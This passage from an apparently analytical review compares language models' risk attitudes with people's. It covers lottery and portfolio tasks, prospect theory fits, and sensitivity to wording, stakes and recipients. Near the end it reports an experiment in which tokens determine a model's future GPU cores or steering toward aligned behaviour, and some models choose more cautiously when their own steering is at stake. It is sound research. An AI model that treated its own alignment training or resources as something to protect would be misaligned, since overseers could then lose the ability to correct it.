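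Marks and Vollberg found that models that were free to calculate made nearly risk-neutral choices, which suggests that it may not. The two studies used different models and tasks, so it is not clear how much of the difference comes from reasoning.

### Means and standard deviations in place of lotteries

The portfolio task also differs from a lottery because the model is given an expected return and a standard deviation, which do not determine the probabilities of the outcomes. For example, one 100-dollar investment might have equal chances of gaining 40 dollars or losing 20, while another has a 10% chance of gaining 100 dollars and otherwise gains nothing. Both have an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, so Buchanan and Foster's prompt would describe them identically, and their utility formula gives them the same value for any β.

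Under prospect theory with the 1992 median parameters, a chooser would pay about 1.60 dollars to avoid the first, because of loss aversion, and would value the second at about 14.80 dollars, because of probability weighting. The portfolio task cannot detect either effect.

The format may also encourage risk aversion. The prompt describes the choice as an annual financial portfolio and states the risk as a number next to the return. Much financial writing treats risk as a drawback that a higher return must make up for, and a model trained on that writing may apply the same rule here without being as cautious about a coin flip. Buchanan and Foster limit their claims to portfolio choices.

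## Matched comparisons of models and people on the same gambles

Most of the studies described so far compare language models with published human figures, especially the 1992 medians. Those medians come from 25 students who answered different gambles, in a different decade, for a flat fee, so a gap between them and a model's results may have little to do with the model. Researchers can remove most of these differences by asking models and newly recruited people the same questions. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) did this with 20 models and 360 paid participants in the United States.

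### Three pairs of gambles

Ge and colleagues built all their questions from three pairs of gambles. The last two columns show what an expected-value maximiser and a chooser with the 1992 median parameters would each choose.

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected values | EV maximiser | 1992 medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 and 32.64 | A | A |
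| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 | A | B |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 | B | A |

When the same amounts were losses instead of gains, both choosers switched to the other option in all three pairs.

Ge and colleagues either stated the odds or showed a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn from each option. They used four random histories of each length, which made 54 questions in total. Each model received every question in both option orders and with three instructions: answer only, add one sentence of explanation, or add a brief mathematical explanation. It answered each of the resulting 324 prompts ten times at a temperature of 1. Each person answered six questions without the explanation instructions and earned about 24 dollars an hour. The gambles were evidently hypothetical for people too, since payoffs went up to 5,000.

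The study tested 20 models from 2024 and 2025, of which 14 were finished models and six were intermediate training stages of Olmo 3. Seven of the finished models were commercial: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and DeepSeek's R1 and Chat. The other seven were open-weight models from the Qwen and Olmo families.

### Reasoning and conversational models

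Ge and colleagues recorded how often each model chose a given option in each version of each question. They then correlated these rates between every pair of models, between each model and the human participants, and between each model and an expected-value maximiser.

The commercial models fell into two groups. The reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with the expected-value maximiser at 0.86 to 1. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Ge and colleagues class as conversational, correlated with it at less than 0.5. Models in the same group correlated with each other at more than 0.8, and models in different groups typically at about 0.6 or less. The open-weight models split in the same way. Ge and colleagues also made small changes to the opening words of the prompt for eight of the models, and the split remained.

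No commercial model resembled people closely. The highest correlation with the human answers was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the reasoning models were further from people than the conversational ones. But people also had a correlation of only 0.14 with the expected-value maximiser, in large part because of the gambles selected. A chooser who followed the 1992 medians without error would agree with the maximiser on pair 1 and disagree on pairs 2 and 3, which gives a correlation of −0.33 over the six questions with stated odds. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they selected gambles on which people depart most from maximisation. On other gambles the agreement can be very high, as it was for the 1992 students on the four gambles of the fourfold pattern.

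The low correlations between models and people also have a statistical cause, because the human shares varied little from question to question. Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory to the human answers on gambles with stated odds and report a mean squared error of 0.004 and a correlation of 0.79. That correlation leaves at least 1 − 0.79², or 38%, of the variance unexplained, so the human shares had a variance of at most about 0.004/0.38 and a standard deviation of roughly 10 percentage points or less. Sampling error could account for much of that variation. If they spread the 2,160 human answers evenly over the questions and the two orders, each share rests on about 20 answers and has a standard error of up to 11 points. Even a model that exactly matched the true human shares would not have correlated perfectly with such data.

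Ge and colleagues simulated new answers from the observed shares 1,000 times to check the role of chance. The two groups remained, as did their distance from people. This is good evidence that the groups differ from each other, but weaker evidence of how far either is from people, because simulating from noisy shares does not remove the noise already in them.

#### Betting on boxes

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found that reasoning models behave like expected-value maximisers. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, they gave the Cambridge Gambling Task to 120 people and five models: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The player sees ten red and blue boxes, one of which hides a coin, and bets part of the available points on the colour of that box. The split between the colours ranges from 6:4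 to 9:1.

All five models almost always bet on the more common colour, while people did so less reliably, especially at 6:4. Bet sizes differed much more than colour choices. People staked about 25% of their points at 6:4 and more as the odds improved. The two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, staked about 90% at every split. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always staked more than 60%, GPT-4o generally less than 50%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro typically less than 30%, though Gemini raised its bets at the best odds.

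Li and colleagues describe the models as rigid because they adjusted their bets less than people did. For the two reasoning models, this is how someone maximising expected value would bet. If a correct bet wins as much as a wrong one loses, each point staked on the more common colour gains 0.2 points on average at 6:4 and 0.8 at 9:1, so a maximiser always stakes as much as possible. Adjusting the bet to the odds is a sign of risk aversion. For example, someone with logarithmic utility would stake 20% of their points at 6:4 and 80% at 9:1. GPT-4o's moderate, nearly constant bets fit neither pattern.

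### Option order and the gain and loss versions

Ge and colleagues found that option order strongly affected the conversational models' choices but hardly affected the reasoning models'. The conversational models were also much more sensitive to whether a question was about gains or losses. People were closer to the reasoning models in both respects, and Ge and colleagues call it surprising that people were less sensitive to gains and losses than the conversational models were.

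The finding is less surprising given the measure used. Winning 5,000 and losing 5,000 are different outcomes, not two descriptions of the same one, so this comparison does not test the framing effect. The score is 1 minus the gap between the share choosing A among gains and the share choosing B among losses. A chooser who always switches options when gains become losses gets a perfect score. The expected-value maximiser does this, but so does the chooser with the 1992 medians, who takes the sure 3,500 among gains and gambles among losses, so a high score is compatible with the best-known human departure from expected value. A risk-averse chooser who takes the sure amount both times scores zero on that pair without violating expected utility theory.

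Averaging over a population also raises the human score. If half the participants chose A in both versions of a question and half chose B in both, each person would score 0, but the group would split evenly on both gains and losses and score 1. The same happens with option order if half always pick the first option and half always pick the second. The fitted human parameters suggest the group did split about evenly on losses. A model's share, by contrast, comes from one system that usually repeats its answer.

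The conversational models may score low largely because they tend to choose options by position. A model that always picks the first option scores zero for order. It also scores zero for gains and losses, because it chooses the same gamble when gains become losses.

### Fitted parameters

Ge and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the choices with an exponent α, a weighting parameter γ and separate sensitivities for gains and losses. They left out the loss-aversion parameter λ because its effect is indistinguishable from that of sensitivity in gambles with only losses. They allowed sensitivities from 0.01 (nearly random choice) to 1,000 (almost no errors).

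| Chooser | Sensitivity to stated gains / losses | Sensitivity to gains / losses in histories | Correlation of fit, stated | Correlation of fit, histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1,000 / 802 | 460 / 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 832 / 711 | 1,000 / 346 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 815 / 857 | 147 / 100 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 221 / 244 | 4.81 / 23 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
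| DeepSeek-Chat | 181 / 149 | 11 / 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 / 42 | 2.61 / 14 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 205 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 39 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| People | 96 / 0.01 | 7 / 7 | 0.79 | 0.53 |

Sensitivity differs clearly between models and people. People's sensitivity to stated losses is at the lower limit, so the formula predicts an even split whatever the options are. Ge and colleagues interpret this as people choosing almost at random among losses, but people with firm preferences who disagree with one another would produce the same result.

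We can learn very little from the values of α and γ. With stated odds, people have an α of 0.87 and a γ of 0.79, while GPT-5.1 has 0.87 and 0.81. Ge and colleagues take this as a sign that people and most models have similar risk preferences. But GPT-5.1 makes nearly the same choices as Olmo 3 7B Think, whose fitted values are 1.33 and 1.16. In all six questions with stated odds, both models' parameters rank the options in the same order as expected value does, and so do α = 1 and γ = 1, so these questions cannot distinguish the three sets of parameters. The 95% interval for GPT-5.1's α, 1.28 to 1.35, does not even include the estimate of 0.87.

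The human estimates are just as imprecise, with intervals from 0.32 to 3.59 for α and from 0.01 to 2.21 for γ. When Ge and colleagues fitted the standard formula with λ and a single sensitivity to the same human answers, they got an α of 0.04 and a γ of 0.13 with the same mean squared error. Matching the gambles and the date makes the choices comparable, but this set of gambles is too small to give human parameter estimates precise enough to compare with a model's.

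### Stated odds and histories of outcomes

People often choose differently when they learn about a gamble from experience than when they read its odds. Ge and colleagues adapted this idea to models by listing each option's past payoffs in a single prompt. They use the term "description-history gap" for the difference between choices from stated odds and choices from these lists.

Histories made every commercial model less like the expected-value maximiser and more like people. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large for the conversational models. Among the open-weight models, even most of the reasoning models shifted strongly. Models with 30 or 32 billion parameters shifted more than the 7B models but stayed closer to expected value. People, by contrast, came closer to maximising expected value when given histories.

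The direction of the human shift may come from the histories. In pair 1 the expected values differ by only 0.36, but the averages of two histories of 20 payoffs typically differ by about 12, so the option with the lower expected value will look better almost half the time. The reasoning models could hardly have agreed so closely with the benchmark unless Ge and colleagues calculated it from the payoffs shown. If they did, people could often see the better option without calculating, even though the expected values were nearly tied. In pair 3, a win that has a 10% chance never appears in about 12% of histories of 20 payoffs, which also makes the choice easy.

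When a gamble is presented as a history of payoffs, a model has to average a long list of numbers instead of doing a short multiplication. A model that answers immediately may average 100 numbers poorly, so a larger gap does not necessarily show a different attitude to risk. Ge and colleagues rule out the explanation that the histories were too long for the models to read, since the models accept far longer prompts. Many models were also closer to maximising with 100 payoffs than with 20.

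#### Learning from one's own choices

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) studied repeated choices with feedback rather than choices from a finished list. The players were 110 paid people and two conversational models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They chose between two options 100 times without knowing the odds. After each choice, they saw what they had won and what the other option would have given them. People's chance of winning a bonus rose with their points.

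In one version, the model's earlier choices appeared only in the running conversation. In the other, each new prompt also listed all past outcomes. The table gives the percentage of times each model chose option B, with the conversation-only version first.

| Task | Option A | Option B | People | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 for certain | 90% chance of 1, otherwise −10 | 71 | 85 / 74 | 82 / 90 |
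| 2 | 0 for certain | 90% chance of −1, otherwise 10 | 28 | 14 / 16 | 49 / 33 |
| 3 | 50% chance of 6 | 50% chance of 8, in the same rounds as A | 91 | 67 / 96 | 59 / 77 |
| 4 | 50% chance of 6 | 50% chance of 9, in the rounds when A pays nothing | 65 | 50 / 61 | 51 / 53 |

Option B loses 0.1 on average in task 1 and gains 0.1 in task 2. On average, the models resembled people, and both mostly chose the worse option in each task, as if they gave the rare outcome too little weight. Prospect theory predicts the opposite when the odds are stated, but this pattern is common in people who learn from experience.

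The models' sequence of choices differed from people's. A rule that picks whichever option paid more in the last round matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices on average, and 67% of people's. After the rare loss of 10 in task 1, the models avoided option B for one round and then mostly went back to it. People's reaction to the rare event was weakest three rounds after it and then slowly grew again. A surprise also made people, but none of the models, more likely to switch in either direction. Among people who had chosen A in task 1, 48% moved to B after B paid 1 and 58% after B lost 10.

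GPT-4o mini's average of 49% in task 2 has a different explanation. Horowitz and Plonsky found that 92% of the model's choices there matched a rule that keeps an option only if it has just paid a positive amount. Both options in task 2 usually pay zero or less, so a player using this rule mostly alternates between them. The 49% comes from a habit that ignores the size of the payoffs, although it looks like indifference between the gamble and the sure amount.

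In Ge and colleagues' study of the description-history gap, the model reads both histories once and chooses once. In Horowitz and Plonsky's study, it chooses after a long exchange in which the latest message is usually the most relevant. Listing all outcomes removed some of this difference, and Gemini 1.5 Flash then learned to prefer the better option in tasks 3 and 4, but it still did not choose by average payoff in tasks 1 and 2. Horowitz and Plonsky did not test reasoning models, which had the smallest description-history gaps among the commercial models.

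### Whether mathematical training explains the split

Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between their two groups. Their evidence comes from three pairs of open-weight models. The models in each pair have a common origin, but one is conversational and the other was trained for mathematics or reasoning.

| Model | Sensitivity to stated gains / losses | Sensitivity to gains / losses in histories | Correlation of fit, stated | Correlation of fit, histories |
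|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 57 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 2.45 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 1,000 / 403 | 7 / 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 56 / 0.01 | 17 / 2.84 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 726 / 1,000 | 668 / 585 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 215 / 121 | 4.80 / 1.29 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 466 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the odds are stated, the second model in each pair is far more decisive, and its choices are closer to expected value. These pairs provide much better evidence than comparisons of commercial models from different companies, but the two models in a pair differ in more than their mathematical training. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) describes mathematical pre-training, fine-tuning on step-by-step solutions and reinforcement learning, any of which could contribute to the difference.

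The Olmo pair is a poor test of the effect of mathematical training, because both models received it. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the developers began fine-tuning the Instruct model from the version of the Think model that had completed its first round of fine-tuning. They then trained it on about 270,000 further mathematical prompts and used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and general conversation. The finished 7B Instruct model solves 87% of the problems in MATH, a standard benchmark of competition mathematics. The developers removed the habit of reasoning at length because they wanted short, direct answers. The Instruct model's weaker agreement with expected value therefore probably comes from how it answers rather than from an inability to do the arithmetic.

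The history questions also suggest that reasoning before the answer matters more than mathematical training. Qwen2.5 Math 7B follows expected value almost perfectly when the odds are stated, but its sensitivity falls to 7 for gains and below 1 for losses when it has to work from histories. Qwen3 30B Thinking and Olmo 3 7B Think still choose decisively from histories. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models met the axioms of expected utility more often when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Qwen3 4B, one model that did so, showed little loss aversion.

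Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most of the models Ge and colleagues tested closer to expected value. Asking for a mathematical explanation often left them further from it than the single sentence did, and Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from expected value with either kind. These results may not show how reasoning before a choice affects it, because the prompts asked for a choice plus an explanation, so a model could choose first and then justify its choice. Ge and colleagues did not test asking for the explanation first.

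They also compared the Olmo models after each stage of post-training and found no systematic effect of the later stages, so they suspected the first round of fine-tuning. The finding holds for stated odds, where Olmo 3 7B Think was already nearly perfect after the first stage and had little room to improve. With histories, its sensitivity rose from 22 to 1,000 for gains and from 11 to 824 for losses after the second stage, in which developers train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Later training therefore seems to have mattered for the harder questions, though this is one model and one set of gambles.

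## Repeating the measurement with changed wording, stakes and beneficiaries

Most studies so far have measured a model's risk attitude with one prompt or a few versions of it. When researchers did change the wording, the estimates sometimes changed a great deal. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from strongly risk-averse to nearly neutral when Buchanan and Foster printed the same portfolios as a compact list. A risk attitude that depends on the question's layout is hardly a preference. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested this problem most thoroughly in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. They changed one feature of a gamble at a time and covered models as recent as GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, all released in 2026.

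### The base question and its neutral value

In the base question, the model chooses between a sure number of tokens and a coin flip for 20 tokens or nothing. The tokens have no use outside the game. The sure amount runs from 5 to 15 in steps of one, and each amount comes in its own prompt, so the model cannot see the range. The model answers each prompt 50 times. Mikaelson and colleagues fit a logistic curve to the share of answers in which the model picks the sure amount. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which this curve crosses 50%.

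The coin flip has an expected value of 10 tokens, but a risk-neutral model will usually score about 9.5. It gambles when the sure amount is 9, but at 10 the options are worth the same, and most models take the sure amount. The fitted curve therefore places the switch midway between 9 and 10. A risk-neutral model that gambles when the options tie scores about 10.5. Any score between 9 and 11 is thus compatible with maximising expected value, and differences within that range mostly reflect how a model breaks ties.

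Mikaelson and colleagues measured two kinds of stability, and on both measures a higher number means a less stable model. Sampling stability is how closely the answers agree when the same prompt is repeated. They simulated new sets of answers from the observed shares 2,000 times, refitted the curve each time and converted the spread of the results into a standard deviation in tokens. A model that always gambles at 9 tokens and never at 10 gets a low value, and one that wavers between 7 and 11 gets a high one. Perturbation stability is how much the certainty equivalent moves when the prompt changes but the gamble does not. They measured it as the difference between the highest and lowest certainty equivalents across the versions of a prompt.

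### Changes that should not matter

The changes to the prompt were of six types:

- **Order:** The gamble or the sure amount comes first.
- **Answer format:** The model answers in free text, in a structured data format or by multiple choice.
- **Presentation:** The two options appear together or separately.
- **Reasoning:** The model writes out its reasoning or gives only an answer.
- **Rewording:** The prompt gives the same odds as decimals or as "5 in 10 times", puts the options in a table, leaves out an instruction, or adopts another tone, such as legal language or a game show.
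- **Added sentence:** The prompt mentions that it is Tuesday, that most people choose the certain amount, that the tokens are hypothetical, or that the question belongs to an AI safety evaluation.

Mikaelson and colleagues count 37 rewordings and 31 added sentences, although the lists in their appendix contain 30 of each besides the original prompt.

OpenAI's models moved towards risk neutrality over time. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 (2025), 9.29 for GPT-5.1 (2025) and 9.49 for GPT-5.6 (2026). GPT-4.1 was about as cautious as the median student in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study, whose fitted parameters value a coin flip for 20 dollars at 7.5. GPT-5.6 behaves like an expected-value maximiser that takes the sure amount when both options are worth the same. Fitting a utility exponent to its 9.49 would give 0.93, but the slight risk aversion this suggests comes only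 from varying the sure amount in one-token steps.

Among the leading models of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 were almost perfectly stable on both measures, and Claude Opus 5 was the least stable. One sentence in the paper reverses this, but its table gives Opus 5 the higher numbers, which indicate less stability.

Older models were closer to risk-neutral when both options appeared together and when they could reason before answering. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute this to the models' ability to calculate expected value. These two changes differ in kind from the others. Letting a model reason, for example, helps it solve the problem, so a resulting shift is weaker evidence that its preference is arbitrary than a shift caused by option order would be.

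Some of the other changes also give a sensible chooser a reason to answer differently. One rewording adds an instruction to maximise tokens, and one added sentence turns the tokens into compute credits. Mikaelson and colleagues included irrelevant sentences, such as the one about Tuesday, as a control. Another problem is that they measure the gap between the highest and lowest values, which grows with the number of versions. If all versions had the same true certainty equivalent, chance alone would separate the highest and lowest values by about four standard errors among 31 versions and by about one between two. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore also report the gap for the 80% of versions with the least variance, but option order and added sentences are still not comparable on this measure.

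#### Format and language in other experiments

In 2024, the answer format already had fairly little effect on how consistently capable models chose. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the task in which Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 divide 100 points between two risky assets over 25 rounds. The table gives the average CCEI, an index that equals 1 when no choices contradict each other.

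| Model | One question at a time, free answer | All 25 questions in one prompt | 21 preset answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |

The format made the two small models less consistent but did not affect the consistency of the two large ones. A model can still choose consistently within each format and express different attitudes across formats. When Wang, Yao and colleagues replaced free answers with preset ones in a set of games about sharing, cooperation and risk, the answers changed significantly in 11 of 20 combinations of model and decision, including some for each of the four models. A study that offers multiple-choice answers may therefore report a different preference from one that lets the model name a number.

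Lists of sure amounts can cause errors of their own. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) reports that GPT-4o often misjudged the size of the sure amounts when a gamble had a negative expected value, so the researchers asked it to state its certainty equivalent directly. Most experimenters avoid this method with people, because a stated value can differ from what the chooser would do.

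Mikaelson and colleagues wrote all their versions in English, and language may matter more than tone. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered six models between 0.10 and 1,000 euros to put up with an inconvenience. Changing the language of the prompt affected the answers more than any other change, even in a Llama model that otherwise hardly varied. Those choices involved no gamble, but language also made a difference for Payne's models, which took the sure option less often in French than in English when the border dispute was worded as a gain.

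#### Repeating the same prompt

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) separately tested how consistently models choose when the same situation is repeated. They presented six models from 2025 with situations that involved steering a drone, triaging a patient or investing money, and repeated each one 30 times with no memory of earlier answers. Each time, the model rated the risk and then chose among several actions. Among answers with similar risk ratings, the most common action accounted for 99.7% of choices by Claude Sonnet 4.5, 88% by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 80% by Grok 4. For Grok 4, the share was 66% in the triage task.

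These figures overstate stability for some models because they compare only answers with similar ratings. Qwen3-Max scored 100% in the drone task and may have responded consistently to its own ratings, but its ratings of an identical situation varied widely, with a standard deviation of 52% of their mean.

People's answers about risk are only moderately consistent over time. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) cites a study from Basel and Berlin in which people's answers about their risk tolerance had a correlation of 0.57 with their own answers six months later. The average for stated measures of risk-taking was 0.68. These correlations measure whether people keep their rank relative to one another, so they cannot be compared directly with a standard deviation in tokens. Still, models that give the same answer to nearly every repetition of a question are much steadier than any group of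 people in these experiments, partly because people have six months of new experience between answers and a model has none.

### Stakes from 10 dollars to 10 million

A model that chooses consistently on one gamble may still treat a larger one differently. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this with a coin flip that pays either half or one and a half times its expected value, and raised that value from $10 to $10 million. They paired each flip with 41 sure amounts, spaced 2.5% of the expected value apart, and had the models make each choice 50 times.

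Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, both released in 2025, stayed within 4% of neutrality at every level. The four newer models became more cautious as the stakes grew. Claude Sonnet 5 changed most, from a risk premium of about −10% at 10 dollars to about −24% at 10 million. At the top level the flip pays either 5 or 15 million dollars, so a premium of −24% means that Sonnet 5 values the flip the same as a sure 7.6 million, which is 2.4 million less than its expected value.

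Arithmetic does not explain the caution, because the prompt stated the gamble's expected value and asked for reasoning before the answer.

The result also conflicts with the formulas that researchers fit to price lists. With a power utility function x^α, with or without probability weights, multiplying all payoffs by a million also multiplies the certainty equivalent by a million, so the risk premium stays the same as a share of the payoffs. Sonnet 5's premium at 10 dollars corresponds to an α of about 0.25. No positive α is low enough to match its premium at 10 million, since even logarithmic utility, the limit as α approaches zero, gives a certainty equivalent of 8.66 million. An α estimated from small gambles would therefore predict the wrong choices at large stakes for all four newer models.

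Expected utility over total wealth can explain some of this. A person with logarithmic utility and 6 million dollars in total wealth would be almost risk-neutral towards a coin flip between 5 and 15 dollars and would show a premium of −8% for one between 5 and 15 million, which is roughly what GPT-5.6 Sol shows. Sonnet 5 does not fit this explanation, because its premium of −10% at the 10-dollar level would require total wealth of about 3 dollars.

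#### The same models without the stated expected value

Mikaelson and colleagues ran a second set of bare gambles, with expected values from 4 to 200 dollars and different spreads, as a baseline for their other tests. The next table compares the gambles with the widest spread in this set to the stakes experiment. All figures are risk premiums in percent, and those for the stakes experiment are approximate.

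| Model | $5 or $15 | $5m or $15m | $0 or $8 | $0 or $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | −8 | −5 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −5 | −15 | −5 | −5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −5 | −15 | −10 | −17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −10 | −24 | −6 | −14 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | within 4 of 0 | within 4 of 0 | −15 | −38 |
| Qwen3 8B | within 4 of 0 | within 4 of 0 | no usable curve | no usable curve |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not reported | not reported | −7 | −8 |
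| Kimi K3 | not reported | not reported | −20 | −32 |
| GLM-5.2 | not reported | not reported | −31 | −68 |

Because of the step size, a risk-neutral model that takes the sure amount in a tie scores about −1% in the first two columns and −5% in the last two. The gambles in the last two columns also have a wider range of payoffs, so they allow larger premiums.

Llama 4 Maverick ignores stakes in the stakes experiment but is strongly sensitive to them in the bare gambles, where it would accept a sure $123 in place of a coin flip for $400. The most likely explanation is the prompt, since the stakes experiment supplied the expected value and the bare gambles seem not to have. In its reasoning on the bare gambles, Llama treated the decision-maker's risk preferences as unspecified and picked a default that changed with the stakes. This effect is larger than most rewordings in the stability tests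 could have produced, and price-list studies differ in whether they state the expected value.

GLM-5.2 is the most cautious model on bare gambles, and it becomes far more cautious as the stakes grow. Its results on bare gambles in dollars and in tokens agreed, so the unit does not explain its behaviour.

#### Imaginary money

Holt and Laury's participants became clearly more cautious with larger payoffs only when those payoffs were real. The newer models resemble the participants who were paid, which is puzzling because no model received any money. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) leaves open whether a model experiences such a task as hypothetical or real.

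Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may reproduce the human response to large sums from their training data, or that post-training may make them more careful when a decision has larger consequences. A study of games gives some evidence against simple copying. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), multiplying all payoffs by a constant changed a Grok model's cooperation rate by up to 0.636, far more than real stakes usually change people's behaviour. The five models often moved in opposite directions, and much of the change came when payoffs shrank to amounts too small for people to care about. However, cooperation depends on what a player expects from others, so these results may have little bearing on lotteries. The four models in the lottery experiment all moved in the same direction as paid human subjects.

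Wang, Yao and colleagues made the one direct comparison of prompts with and without a hypothetical rule for paying the model. The rule made no substantial difference to the consistency of their four models. They did not report whether it changed the models' attitude to risk.

The dependence on stakes matters most to someone who tests a model on small sums before trusting it with large ones. GPT-5.6 Sol looks risk-neutral at 10 dollars but would turn down some favourable gambles at 10 million. A household with one retirement account may want this caution, but a fund that spreads its money over thousands of positions would lose expected return because of it.

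### Choosing for itself, for another AI or for a person

Mikaelson and colleagues next kept the coin flip for 20 tokens and changed who would receive them. The model chose for itself, for another AI or for a human. In the last two cases, it had to estimate what the recipient would prefer. The table shows the certainty equivalents in tokens, where 9.5 is neutral.

| Model | For itself | For another AI | For a human |
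|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 9.48 | 7.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.50 | 9.46 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 9.18 | 7.76 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 9.58 | 8.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.86 | 9.58 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.50 | 9.58 | 9.50 |

Five of the nine models' choices varied with the recipient to a statistically reliable degree, and all five were most cautious for the human. When choosing for the human, Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 gave up more than a token of expected value compared with choosing for themselves. Kimi K3 and Opus 5 valued the human's coin flip at a little under 8, close to the 7.5 that the 1992 parameters imply. They may be predicting human risk aversion accurately, or applying a general rule of being careful with other people's property. The experiment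 cannot distinguish between these explanations because the models' responses did not include a prediction of how cautious the person would be.

Llama 4 Maverick is only technically one of the five. Its values of 10.44 and 9.58 differ because, when the sure amount is exactly 10 tokens and both options have the same expected value, it gambles for itself but takes the sure amount for a person. Gemini's shift to 9.10 is real but small. The model sometimes takes a sure 9 tokens for a person instead of a gamble with an expected value of 10 tokens.

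GLM-5.2's risk attitude also depends on the prompt. The model is risk-neutral when told to choose for itself, but when the prompt names no recipient, its certainty equivalent for a coin flip between 0 and 8 dollars is 2.75 dollars, 31% below the expected value. Naming a recipient, or some other difference between the two prompts, removed nearly all of its risk aversion.

### Attaching GPU cores, steering or money

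The tokens in these choices are worthless, so Mikaelson and colleagues then attached consequences to them. When the recipient was the model itself or another AI, the final number of tokens determined either how many extra GPU cores it would get for future tasks or how strongly its future responses would be steered towards helpful and aligned behaviour. The prompts gave no exchange rate for either. When the recipient was a human, each token was worth 10 dollars.

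The table shows how much each consequence changed the certainty equivalent, in tokens, compared with when the same recipient's tokens were worthless. A negative number means more caution, a zero means the shift was not statistically reliable, and a dash means the answers were too irregular to use.

| Model | Itself, GPU cores | Itself, steering | Another AI, GPU cores | Another AI, steering | Human, money |
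|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.51 | −1.06 | −0.89 | −1.18 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 | −0.22 | −0.31 | −0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | −0.45 | +0.14 | −0.26 | −0.35 |
| Kimi K3 | −0.29 | −0.73 | 0 | −0.59 | +0.39 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.27 | −0.24 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | −0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
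| Qwen3 8B | 0 | – | – | – | −0.10 |

Eight of the nine models responded to at least one consequence. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable shift, and 18 of those were towards the sure amount. The direction is therefore well supported, but most shifts are small, and only two exceed one token, both in Opus 5's steering comparisons. For example, a shift of −0.25 from the neutral value of 9.5 means the model took the sure amount in a minority of its answers at 9 tokens.

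Steering had a larger effect than GPU cores in all six cases where the two differed reliably. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest this is because steering would alter the recipient's behaviour directly, while GPU cores are only a resource. Another possible reason is that models associate the word "aligned" with their safety training, which makes them more careful in general.

They also found that changing from the model's own worthless tokens to a person's money produced a shift equal to the sum of the shifts from the two separate steps, and concluded that recipient and consequence do not interact. The two would have been equal whatever the models did, because the shift from A to C always equals the shift from A to B plus the shift from B to C. Testing for an interaction would also require the model to play for money on its own behalf, which they did not try.

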